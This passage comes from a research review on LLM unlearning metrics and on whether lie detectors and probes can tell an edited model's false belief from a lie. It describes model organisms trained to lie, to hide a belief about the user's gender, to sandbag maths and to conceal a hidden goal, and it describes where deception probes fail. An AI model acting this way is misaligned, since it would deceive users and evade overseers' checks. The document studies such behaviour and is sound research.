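A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means as much of it is gone as in the retain model. A model's overall score is the average over all facts.

#### A worked example

Lee and colleagues give the figures for one fact, that an author writes historical fiction. They used DPO to make the model prefer "I don't know" to the original answers. The model has 16 layers, numbered from 0, and the published figures include these:

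| Layer | Patching: Δ₁ | Patching: Δ₂ | Patching: ratio | Logit lens: Δ₁ | Logit lens: Δ₂ | Logit lens: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | not counted | – | – | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

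For patching, multiplying each Δ₁ by its ratio and summing the results gives 0.861. Dividing that by the sum of the Δ₁ values, 4.249, gives about 0.20. The full score, which also includes the layers between these, is 0.209, so by this measure most of the fact is still there.

The logit lens, applied here with the full model's output matrix, skips the remaining layers and gives nearly the opposite result, 0.801. At layer 15, no layers remain to skip, so the two methods agree exactly. At layer 13, the lens shows a drop of 2.465 for the unlearned model but only 0.926 for the retain model. The larger drop probably means that unlearning moved the hidden state to where the output matrix can't decode the fact, but later layers can still turn it into the answer. The literal reading, that the unlearned model has less information about this author than a model never trained on them, is less likely.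 Capping the ratio at 1 hides the excess, so the drop looks like complete erasure.

The last-layer result also suggests that the fact isn't hidden very deeply. When the full model's output matrix is applied to the unlearned model's final hidden state, a drop of 0.436 leaves each token of the fact with about 65% of its original probability on average (e^−0.436). Unlearning usually changes the output matrix very little; Hong and colleagues, for instance, found cosine similarities above 0.999 between the matrices before and after. So the unlearned model would probably still write "historical fiction" fairly readily if it were given the beginning of the answer, and training may have mainly taught it to begin differently.

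### How far to trust the score

To test a measure like this, researchers need models whose knowledge they are sure about. For *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on the facts, in formats ranging from biographies to paraphrased questions, and 30 on similar text without them. Lee and colleagues' score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.971. The best measure based only on outputs, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, reached 0.947, and the logit lens reached 0.927. The best cutoff for Lee and colleagues' score was 0.77.

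None of these 60 models had gone through unlearning. The test shows that the score distinguishes models that have learned the facts from models that haven't, but it can't show how well the score detects what remains after unlearning, because nobody has an independent record of what remains. The test is also unlikely to reveal the logit lens failure from the worked example, since that failure came from unlearning.

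The score roughly follows the share of facts in the forget set that a model has never seen. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored between 0.10 and 0.15, depending on size, when trained without a tenth of the set, and between 0.46 and 0.50 when trained without half of it.

Lee and colleagues also tested 150 unlearned models, made from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters using eight methods at various settings. They checked whether the score stays stable when the weights are stored at lower precision, and whether it changes in much the same way as the retain model's score after one more round of training on the forget set. On a combined rating of both properties, where 1 is ideal, the score reached 0.932, the highest of the 20 measures they compared. The output measure that had almost matched it at separating the two groups reached only 0.379, mainly because it changed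 so much after the extra training.

#### Scores by method

For each method, the researchers chose the setting that did best on a combination of forgetting, privacy and general ability, without using the Depth Score:

| Method | What it trains the model to do | Depth Score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Match the original model's predictions with the forget-set tokens made less likely | 0.871 |
| AltPO | Prefer invented alternative answers | 0.816 |
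| SimNPO | Avoid the old answers, using a simplified form of NPO | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the old answers | 0.686 |
| RMU | Move hidden states towards a random target | 0.667 |
| NPO | Avoid the old answers | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | Make the old answers less likely while training on the retain set | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Write "I don't know" | 0.251 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO exceed 0.77, but the settings matter about as much as the method. When Lee and colleagues also used the Depth Score to choose settings, they picked a higher learning rate for NPO, and NPO's score rose by 0.199, to about 0.82. The table is therefore weak evidence that one method unlearns more deeply than another.

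A high score also doesn't mean that unlearning went well. Because the score is capped at 1, a badly damaged hidden state looks the same as one from the retain model. UNDIAL has the highest score, but it got only 0.091 out of 1 on a privacy measure based on membership inference tests. These tests use a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data, and their results for the UNDIAL model were very different from those for the retain model.

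RMU ranks in the middle on the Depth Score, although it left less information about the forget set than any other unlearning method in Goel and colleagues' audit. The results may differ because the audit used only the last hidden state, whereas the Depth Score averages over layers. Lee and colleagues' version of RMU changes the weights of only three neighbouring layers. If these are late in the network, the earlier layers keep all their information, which lowers the score.

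#### "I don't know" on yes-or-no questions

The scores also vary by type of question. In one model trained to write "I don't know", the average was 0.624 for 21 yes-or-no questions, but between 0.025 and 0.049 for names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions. Lee and colleagues suggest that the training changes deeper layers for yes-or-no questions because "I don't know" works as a negation of "yes", but it has no such relation to a person's name.

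The way the researchers split the answers could explain the difference more simply. For a yes-or-no question, the fact is the first word of the answer, which is where training replaced "Yes" with "I don't know". For a name, the model has already received "The author's full name is" before the measurement starts. Training on "I don't know" didn't include continuations from that point, so the model may continue as before. Putting a few words before each "yes" would separate the two explanations. If the score then fell to the level of the other questions, the difference would depend on where in the answer the researchers measure, not on the kind of knowledge.

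### Can the receiving model supply the answer?

The Depth Score patches hidden states only where the model is about to produce the fact. The full model's hidden states at the author's name stay in place, and attention in the later layers can read them. The full model might therefore retrieve the answer by itself, and a patched hidden state would look intact even if the fact had been erased from it.

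Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, raise this objection to earlier patching studies in general. If the receiving model already knows a fact, a successful patch doesn't show that the patched state carried it. In September 2026 they reported an experiment that avoids this problem by patching into a retain model. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all of TOFU and another, the retain model, on all but ten of its authors (5% of the data). They then copied a single hidden state, at the last position, from the first model into the second.

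The retain model predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget-set answers correctly on its own, and all of them with the copied state. The 61% includes predictable phrases, because Kim and colleagues count every token of an answer. Some of it may also come from regularities in the benchmark. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that training on TOFU's retain data alone can improve a model's answers about the forget set. The retain model couldn't predict the other 39% unaided, so the copied state must have supplied what was missing.

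Complete success is less informative if the copied state comes from the last layer, because only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain, and almost any closely related model would produce the same word. How early the patch starts to work is more informative. For each token, Kim and colleagues found the earliest layer from which copying succeeded at that layer and every later one, and this layer varied widely between tokens. They describe the model as forming the answer up to that layer and only reading it out afterwards, which a model that never learned the fact can do just as well.

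However, their donor is the model before unlearning. The experiment therefore shows that an intact model's hidden state can carry a fact in a form that a retain model can use, but it provides no evidence about what unlearning leaves behind. Copying hidden states from an unlearned model into a retain model would answer the objection, but neither study reports this test. If the retain model then named the right genre, the information could only have come from the unlearned model. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the information might still be in the hidden states in a form that the retain model's layers can't process.

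#### What the first stage corrects

The first stage of the Depth Score partly answers the objection, because it measures how much the full model can supply by itself. In the example of the historical novelist, patching in the retain model's state at layer 15 lowers the log-probability by 1.713, because the full model has no layers left to retrieve anything. Patching at layer 7 lowers it by only 0.053, so the full model recovers about 97% of the loss. It recovers about 80% at layer 9, 51% at layer 11 and 24% at layer 13.

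The objection is therefore right about the early layers. But these layers hardly affect the score, because it weights each layer by Δ₁, and layers 13 and 15 have 71% of the weight among the layers shown. Even at layer 15, where the full model can't contribute, the ratio is only 0.254, so the low score in this example can't be due to the receiver alone.

Dividing Δ₂ by Δ₁ also corrects for the receiver's help if the full model helps equally whichever state it receives, but it may not. A retain model often gives a specific wrong answer. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, it names a geology author from Karachi as Anaya Jehangir, when the name in the forget set is Hina Ameen. A hidden state that strongly favours the wrong name may stop the full model from retrieving the right one. An unlearned model's state might favour no name, so the full model could still retrieve the right one. Δ₂ would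 then be much smaller than Δ₁, and the name would seem to have survived even if unlearning had erased it. Patching in states from a model that had never trained on any of the invented authors would help show how large this effect is.

The first stage also has little effect on how the unlearned models rank. When Lee and colleagues left it out and averaged Δ₂ over all layers and facts, the 150 models came out in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.994. So if the full model helped states from one unlearning method more than states from another, the first stage probably wouldn't correct the ranking.

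#### Unlearning at the layer where the answer forms

Kim and colleagues used their result to design an unlearning method, also called TULIP. For each token, it finds the earliest layer from which the logit lens keeps showing the right answer. It then trains the model so that the hidden state at that layer is at right angles to the answer's entry in the output matrix, while hidden states on the retain set stay close to the original.

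Kim and colleagues chose the logit lens because it was more accurate than two lenses that need training at locating the point where patching starts to work. This is compatible with the lens's failure in Lee and colleagues' example, because Kim and colleagues applied it to an intact model, whose late hidden states the output matrix can usually decode. After TULIP, the lens would be a poor test, because the training removes what the lens decodes.

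On the 5% split of TOFU, the outputs of the 8-billion-parameter model resembled those of a retain model much more closely after TULIP than after RMU or NPO. The p-value of a test for whether the two models differ averaged 0.89 for TULIP, 0.14 for RMU and 0.24 for NPO. When the researchers stored the weights at 4-bit precision, TULIP's figure fell to 0.30. They suggest that a change along a single direction is too narrow to survive this rounding. They report neither a Depth Score nor a patching test for models unlearned with TULIP, so it is unknown whether TULIP unlearns more deeply than RMU or NPO.

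### Invented authors and larger models

Both patching experiments use facts that the model learned in finetuning, and such facts may be unusually easy to remove. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared knowledge from finetuning with knowledge from original training in models that handle images as well as text. They matched real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented landmarks, and taught the models the invented ones by finetuning. Under NPO, knowledge from finetuning collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge from original training declined much more slowly.

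They also explain why the two might differ. A developer can always remove finetuned facts by restoring the weights from before finetuning, without losing any of the model's earlier knowledge. A fact from original training has no such earlier version to restore, and it may also be connected to other things the model knows. Under certain assumptions, Chew and colleagues prove that removing enough of such a fact must damage some other knowledge. If text-only models behave similarly, a method that scores 0.7 on invented authors may leave considerably more of a fact like Curie's discovery of radium.

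Hong and colleagues studied facts from original training, and their evidence also points to suppression, but their recovery measure isn't comparable with the Depth Score. Such facts have no retain model, so researchers could run only the second stage. They could then compare unlearning methods, but they wouldn't know how large a drop to expect from complete erasure.

All 150 unlearned models had 1 billion parameters, so the score is also untested on larger unlearned models. The checks at 3 and 8 billion parameters used only models trained without some of the data. The score covers only short facts, such as a name or a genre, and has not been tested on knowledge that takes several steps to express, such as how to carry out a cyberattack.

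## Can lie detectors tell an edited model's false belief from a lie?

Researchers using a truth probe have to know which fact to ask about, because the probe classifies statements that someone supplies. A lie detector classifies the model's own answers, so it could let someone check a released model without knowing what a developer had changed. Suppose an edited model answers that Marie Curie discovered krypton. If it still believes that she discovered radium, the answer is a lie in the broad sense of a statement the speaker believes is false (some definitions also require an intent to deceive), and a good detector should flag it. If the edit has displaced the old fact, the answer is an honest mistake, and the detector shouldn't flag it.

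The model may also have learned to produce "krypton" as a reflex after certain words, without representing the answer as false at that moment, even if it would choose radium in another context. Cooney and colleagues count an answer as a lie only if the model knows in that context that it is lying, so by their definition a perfect detector wouldn't flag a reflex either. An unflagged answer could therefore be a false belief, a reflex or a lie that the detector missed.

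### What a deception probe learns

Researchers fit a truth probe to true and false statements, but they fit a deception probe to text in which the model is being honest or dishonest, usually because the prompt tells it to be. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a widely copied deception probe in 2025. As von Klinski and colleagues describe the method, each training statement is a true scientific fact that appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. A logistic regression learns to distinguish the two conditions using the hidden states at every token of the statement except the last five. Because the statement is the same both times, the probe can only learn how the instruction changes the hidden states, and nothing about whether the statement is true.

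The choice of statements used to train such probes seems to matter little. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the subject and form of the training facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in the probes' performance in Gemma 2 9B.

This is a reason to doubt deception probes on edited models. Nobody instructs the edited model to be dishonest about Curie, so its hidden states may lack what that instruction adds, even if the model represents "Marie Curie discovered krypton" as false. A truth probe could then label the sentence false while the deception probe detects no deception.

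The probe's best-known result was also too high. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it, instead of 1% of replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in a role-playing test, down from 96%.

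### Models that researchers trained to lie

Most tests of lie detectors use prompts that tell or encourage a model to lie. An edited model is more like a model organism, which is deliberately trained to show a behavior such as lying. In both cases, training has changed what the model says, and the prompt looks ordinary. But a model organism is a fair test of a lie detector only if the model believes the opposite of what it says.

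Cooney and colleagues (June 2026) surveyed seven families of existing open model organisms and found little evidence that the models actually lie. The researchers who built three of the families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of these groups said its models probably didn't think of themselves as underperforming on purpose. Other models hinted at a secret word without ever stating it, but they may have learned only to give hints, without holding any secret. The strongest case was a model with two versions, one that treated every user as a man and one that treated every user as a woman. Both denied knowing the user's gender, but in new situations the version trained to assume a woman assumed a man 23% of the time.

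Many of these organisms started from Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself are unreliable. Between 17.5% and 20% of the unmodified model's answers contained confessions to hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. Slocum and colleagues used the same Llama model for most of their SDF experiments, so a detector that relies on the model's self-reports would be a poor choice for those experiments.

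#### Thirteen organisms with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues then built organisms that reason in writing before they answer. For each organism, they wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected a model's answers under that prompt, had another model make small corrections, and trained on the corrected answers without the prompt. The seven behaviours included inventing citations and deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. They trained each behaviour into two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters and dropped one combination that didn't lie consistently, which left 13 organisms.

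One of them believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and uses the feminine form. When asked directly for the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer but then denies knowing. For their tests, Cooney and colleagues kept only the answers whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. They also checked some of the beliefs on new tasks. The gender organisms acted on theirs in 60% of cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other, and the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming in response to 94% of new maths questions.

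For comparison, they collected prompted lies from 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, and the researchers used only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested four detectors: Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, a new probe called Did-You-Lie, a classifier based on unrelated questions, and a language model that acted as judge. All four worked better on more capable models. On the trained organisms, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse:

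| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | Hidden states during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Hidden state at the model's yes or no when asked whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

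These figures are medians. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, so part of its fall in balanced accuracy comes from a threshold that no longer fits.

The judge reached 0.82 on the trained organisms. It had an advantage because it read the reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues had selected answers whose reasoning revealed the belief. Such a judge would help little with a model that ROME had edited to say "krypton", unless the model happened to write that the true answer was radium.

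Training seems to explain only part of the fall. When Cooney and colleagues gave an unmodified Qwen model the gender organisms' system prompts, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5, so both methods seem to miss this kind of lie however it is produced. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 with the prompts, so its lower score on the trained versions probably comes from training. If finetuning on explicit lies can hide them from a probe, an edit might have a similar effect, but results from these organisms can't establish that.

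### The same denial from a liar and an honest model

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026) reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, most of which contain true or false statements about something established earlier in the same conversation. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that combines hidden states from six layers and many tokens. On seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms, it reached a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Linear probes trained on the same data but using only one layer and one token reached between 0.74 and 0.86, so using more of the hidden states accounts for a good part of the improvement.

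In that comparison, the probe's input included the reasoning in which the model states its hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran a test that left out the reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and included an eighth organism of their own. The probe's median AUROC in this test was 0.91. Comparing the model's probabilities of answering yes and no gave the same median without a probe. At a threshold that flagged no more than 2% of honest denials, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies.

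Their new organism steers business customers towards an invented cloud company and denies doing so, but it treats users of the free service normally. Only one line of the system prompt identifies which kind of user it has. The same denial is therefore a lie when made to business customers and true when made to free users. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the true ones.

To judge the krypton answer, a detector would have to make the same distinction between a model that says "krypton" while believing "radium" and one that believes "krypton". The experiment shows that probes can sometimes do this when the text doesn't reveal the difference. But the organism's training rewarded it for reasoning about a secret and then concealing it. A weight edit doesn't train the model to conceal anything, and the false answer may not involve any such reasoning or concealment.

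### Establishing the belief first

To measure how many lies a detector catches, researchers need answers they already know are lies. They must therefore establish what the model believes by some other method, which is itself a kind of lie detector. As a result, the tests can include only lies that some method has already exposed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this lack of trustworthy examples is the main obstacle to progress in the field.

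The maths organism shows how hard this circularity is to avoid. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on its denials. They suspect that the probe was right and the denials were mislabelled as lies, because the model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when asked about it in isolation. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it was "trained to" underperform, whereas other organisms wrote about what they do or know. This organism was also the hardest for a separate tool that interprets hidden states. When the conversation already contained one of its deliberately wrong answers, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93.

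This organism had the best-established belief in Cooney and colleagues' test on new tasks. The two findings are compatible if the belief is active when the model does maths and mostly inactive when someone asks about its habits. But this explanation risks being circular, because a detector can never clearly fail if its failure can count as evidence that the model wasn't lying.

#### Why SDF doesn't solve the problem

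Smith and colleagues initially hoped that researchers could use SDF to implant a belief, train the model to deny it, and know for certain that the denials were lies. They gave up that hope. Ordinary finetuning changes what a model does without necessarily changing what it believes. SDF aims to change beliefs, but researchers have to check whether it worked in the same ways they would check any other belief. Smith and colleagues cite Slocum and colleagues' mixed results as an example.

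Training a model to deny a belief makes it harder to check whether the model holds it, because asking no longer reveals it. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect more than direct answers. For example, a model's belief about the user's gender affects its French translations. An edited model could similarly be given a task that depends on which element Curie discovered but doesn't ask about it, though the model might still be playing a role.

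#### Applying the usual tests to an edited fact

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: a clear statement of it in the conversation, the answer the model gives when researchers remove the pressure to lie, or training that the model could hardly have learned from without absorbing the claim. None of these settles the krypton case. If researchers put a document about radium in the prompt, they would learn how the model responds to documents, but little about what it believed without one. They can't remove the pressure to say "krypton" by changing the prompt, because the pressure is in the weights. After SDF, the third kind of evidence supports both answers, since the original training taught the model "radium" and the synthetic documents taught it "krypton".

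It may be easier to show that the edited model's answer is a reflex. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation to see whether the behaviour depends on what the listener believes or wants. They contrast a poker player, who bluffs because of what an opponent will think, with an opossum, which plays dead when threatened. A model edited with ROME looks more like the opossum, because the edit inserts much the same vector at "Curie" whoever is asking. This is evidence against strategic deception, but the model might still represent the finished sentence as false.

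### Answering in character

A model can also give false answers because it is playing a character. von Klinski and colleagues tested this with 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. The flat-earther's false answers therefore count as lies even though the character believes them. The researchers justify this on the grounds that users hear the same falsehood either way.

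Most of the eight existing probes at first seemed to work on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a character's system prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built tests that separate truth from other properties. In one, earlier examples made the false answer more likely than the true one. In another, the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it, as when the prompt asks for square brackets and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]" for 7 + 6. The AUROCs for four of the probes were:

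| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | False answer more likely | False answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honesty instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Truth probe adapted to chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Several probes had apparently learned to detect whether a reply followed instructions. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe in the last row with added questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on the last two tests are unsurprising, since the added questions removed the shortcuts those tests target. Its result on the test where both answers follow the character's prompt is better evidence, but the researchers didn't test the probe on lies that training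 had instilled.

The test with likely falsehoods matters most for edited models. Every successful edit makes the false answer, such as "krypton", more likely than the true one, "radium", so a probe that responds to likelihood instead of honesty will rate the false answer as honest whatever the model believes. On this evidence, the truth probe is a safer choice than the Goldowsky-Dill probe. It also scored well when both answers followed the character's prompt, although, like the other probes, it favored replies that follow instructions.

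The definition of a lie is a separate problem, because it depends on the answer the ordinary assistant gives. In an edited model that answer is "krypton", so "krypton" would count as honest even if every truth probe labelled it false.

A prompt may also change what a model believes, as Slocum and colleagues' results with prompted models suggested. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it hard to make Gemini drop the claim. When they gave it more theatrical roles, such as a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House, it almost always returned to its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. They suggest that the difference depends on how plausible the model finds the prompt. A detector that flagged the answers from theatrical roles but not the claim to be Qwen might be working correctly, but a benchmark that labelled both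 as lies would count the unflagged claim as an error.

### Truths that developers trained models not to state

Some released models provide a more natural test. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deny certain facts about politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied this in two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 generated 960 questions, and the researchers chose 100 that the larger model tended to answer inaccurately. They used 90 of these for testing, and drew on an uncensored model's responses to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers might contain.

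The models clearly still store many of these facts. They often asserted falsehoods but sometimes answered the same questions correctly. Under ordinary questioning, ten answers per question from the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts. Finetuning that encouraged honesty raised this to 73%. The finetuning data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the model itself. These percentages don't measure how many facts censored models store in general, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that sometimes produced true answers over ones the models always refused to answer.

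This is suppression, but the model may not represent the censored facts as true. Its original training data presumably included both official Chinese accounts and foreign ones, and the model may have learned both without representing either as true.

Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. It judged them almost as well as the uncensored model did. Asking it directly whether its last answer contained errors was less reliable, and the smaller of the two models tested reported errors more often after true answers than after false ones. The researchers also trained probes on honest and dishonest instructions, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had. On the smaller model, the probes did nearly as well as having the model classify its own answers, but they did worse on the larger one.

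So a model can give a false answer and then rate it as false, and it does this best when the answer seems to come from someone else. The same test would be easy to run on the krypton model. If the model rated the krypton answer as inaccurate, it would be using the old fact. A rating of accurate would be ambiguous, because the edit might have displaced the old fact or might have left it in place and changed the rating as well as the answer. The edit could affect both because ROME acts wherever "Curie" appears in the text, whereas censorship training mostly affects how a model replies to users.

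Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on the same 90 questions with newer models. In the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, and in the much larger Kimi K3, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 when the researchers added the question about truthfulness. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. These results cover only the clearest cases, because the researchers used only answers that a judge had rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly true, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The true answers also came from at most 22 questions per model, so differences in subject may have helped the probes.

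The high scores still contrast with the results for trained organisms. One possible reason is that censored models make false statements about the world, while the organisms lie about themselves. An edited fact about Curie is also about the world, so it resembles the censored facts in this respect. However, SDF is meant to give a model a consistent belief, while developers who censor a model aren't trying to make it consistently believe the official account.

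### When the answer is "I don't know"

An unlearned model may deny knowing the answer to a question. The denial is honest if unlearning has erased the fact, but false if the model still knows it. In November 2026, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues studied a similar case in *The Geometry of Lies*, using Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. In one part of the collection, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests have shown that it does know.

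Wording alone can give a detector a misleadingly high score. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so flagging every denial would give an AUROC of 0.92. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only the 78 lies and 112 honest denials that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Directions based on honest and deceptive characters mostly failed to separate the lies from the honest denials, because the directions had responded mainly to the wording.

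The researchers then looked for a direction that represents whether the model knows the answer. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded details of real places. After every question they inserted the same denial, and they took the difference between the average hidden states for the two sets:

knowledge direction = average over known questions − average over unknowable questions

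This direction separated the lies from identical honest denials clearly in two of the four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. It may reflect something besides knowledge, because a classifier that saw only the text could tell the two sets of training questions apart 95% of the time. When the researchers allowed false alarms on at most 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested caught half of the lies in any model.

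Unlearning that trains a model to write "I don't know" might also change how the model represents what it knows. Because the knowledge direction depends on that representation, the denial would then be classified as honest even if the weights still held the fact.

### Testing a detector on an edited fact

No known study has run a standard lie detector on a fact changed by a weight edit, SDF or unlearning. The closest work is Dingeto's recognition probe for unlearned models, which is used to detect the right answer rather than to assess the model's own. Wang et al. and Slocum et al. applied truth probes to SDF models, but they tested statements supplied by the researchers, so their results don't show whether a detector would flag the models' own answers.

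Invented facts would allow a fairer test than real ones. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that an invented chemist discovered one element, then edit it to name another. They could teach a second copy only the new answer. Because the second copy would never have learned the old answer, a detector that flagged its answer as a lie would be wrong. A third copy, never taught about the chemist, could receive the same edit as the first to show whether the detector merely reacts to traces of editing.

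If the detector flagged the first copy's answers far more often than those of the other two, the first copy would probably still represent the old fact as true. If it didn't, the researchers would need to know whether the detector could catch a lie about this chemist at all. Before editing the first copy, while it still gives the old answer, they could tell it to name the wrong element and see whether the detector flags the reply.

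## Is an edited model lying, mistaken or neither?

Whether a detector should flag the krypton answer depends on what counts as a lie and on what it takes for a language model to believe something. Philosophers disagree about both, and for some edited models their views lead to different conclusions about whether to flag the answer.

### What counts as a lie

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is stating something you believe to be false with the intention that the listener believe it. The statement needn't be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is misleading them, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied by saying something true. Someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood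 is only mistaken. Checking the edited model's answer against the history of chemistry therefore shows whether the answer is accurate, but not whether it is a lie.

Many philosophers don't think lying requires an intention to deceive. A witness who testifies untruthfully because she fears the defendant's associates may not want anyone in court to believe her, yet it seems natural to say she lied. Cooney and colleagues also leave intent out of their definition. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues include it in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), but they build it into their test scenarios and don't check for it separately. Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned with strategic deception. Citing Ward and colleagues' *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) among others, they define it as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something.

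Some philosophers also weaken the condition on belief, requiring only that the speaker doesn't believe the statement to be true. On this view a confidently stated guess can be a lie, though others would call it bullshitting. The difference matters for unlearned models, which may have no belief about the right answer.

AI researchers disagree about the context in which a model must hold the contrary belief for its answer to be a lie. Cooney and colleagues require it in the context of the lie itself, but note that some earlier studies accept a contrary belief held in any context. *How to catch an AI liar* instead counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly under typical question-answering prompts. Suppose the edited model answers "krypton" to all ordinary questions but writes "radium" when it continues an encyclopedia article. Its "krypton" answer is a lie if a contrary belief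 in any context is enough and the article reveals one, but not under the test in *How to catch an AI liar*.

A case Pepp discusses in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum* supports looking at the context. A British professor's hiring decisions show that deep down she believes British degrees are superior. She isn't aware of this, and has concluded from the evidence that foreign degrees are just as good. To fend off budget cuts, she tells a newspaper that British universities are the best in the world. Pepp thinks she is lying, even though she said what she believes deep down. One explanation is that lying depends on whether the speaker would inwardly disagree with the statement if she considered it. Pepp finds counterexamples to this proposal too, but the case still shows that a person's deepest belief doesn't always decide whether she is lying. If so, finding radium deep in a model's weights may not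 decide whether the model is lying.

### Belief as a representation inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for beliefs in a model's hidden states, because researchers can inspect a model's internals much more easily than a person's. They set four requirements for a representation, together with the probe that decodes it, to count as belief-like:

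| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe is right about settled facts that the model should know |
| Coherence | A statement and its negation get opposite ratings, rewordings get the same rating, and the probe also works on combined statements |
| Uniformity | The same probe works across subjects, such as cities and chemistry |
| Use | Changing the representation changes the model's output as a changed belief should |

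Each requirement is a matter of degree. The accuracy requirement applies only to subjects where we expect the model to be right, so it still allows for false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting an unknown language. The interpreter has to assume that the speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can then identify their errors. For an edited model, researchers would check accuracy on unedited facts and then look at the rating for krypton.

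To illustrate what it means for a model to use a representation, they imagine a model advising someone who is about to go out in the rain. Researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that representation.

This requirement excludes much of what probes find in edited models. If a probe labels the radium sentence true but changing that representation doesn't affect what the model writes, the model doesn't believe the sentence by this standard. The evidence is incomplete for most edits because researchers have usually tested accuracy and, to some extent, uniformity, but not use.

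### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

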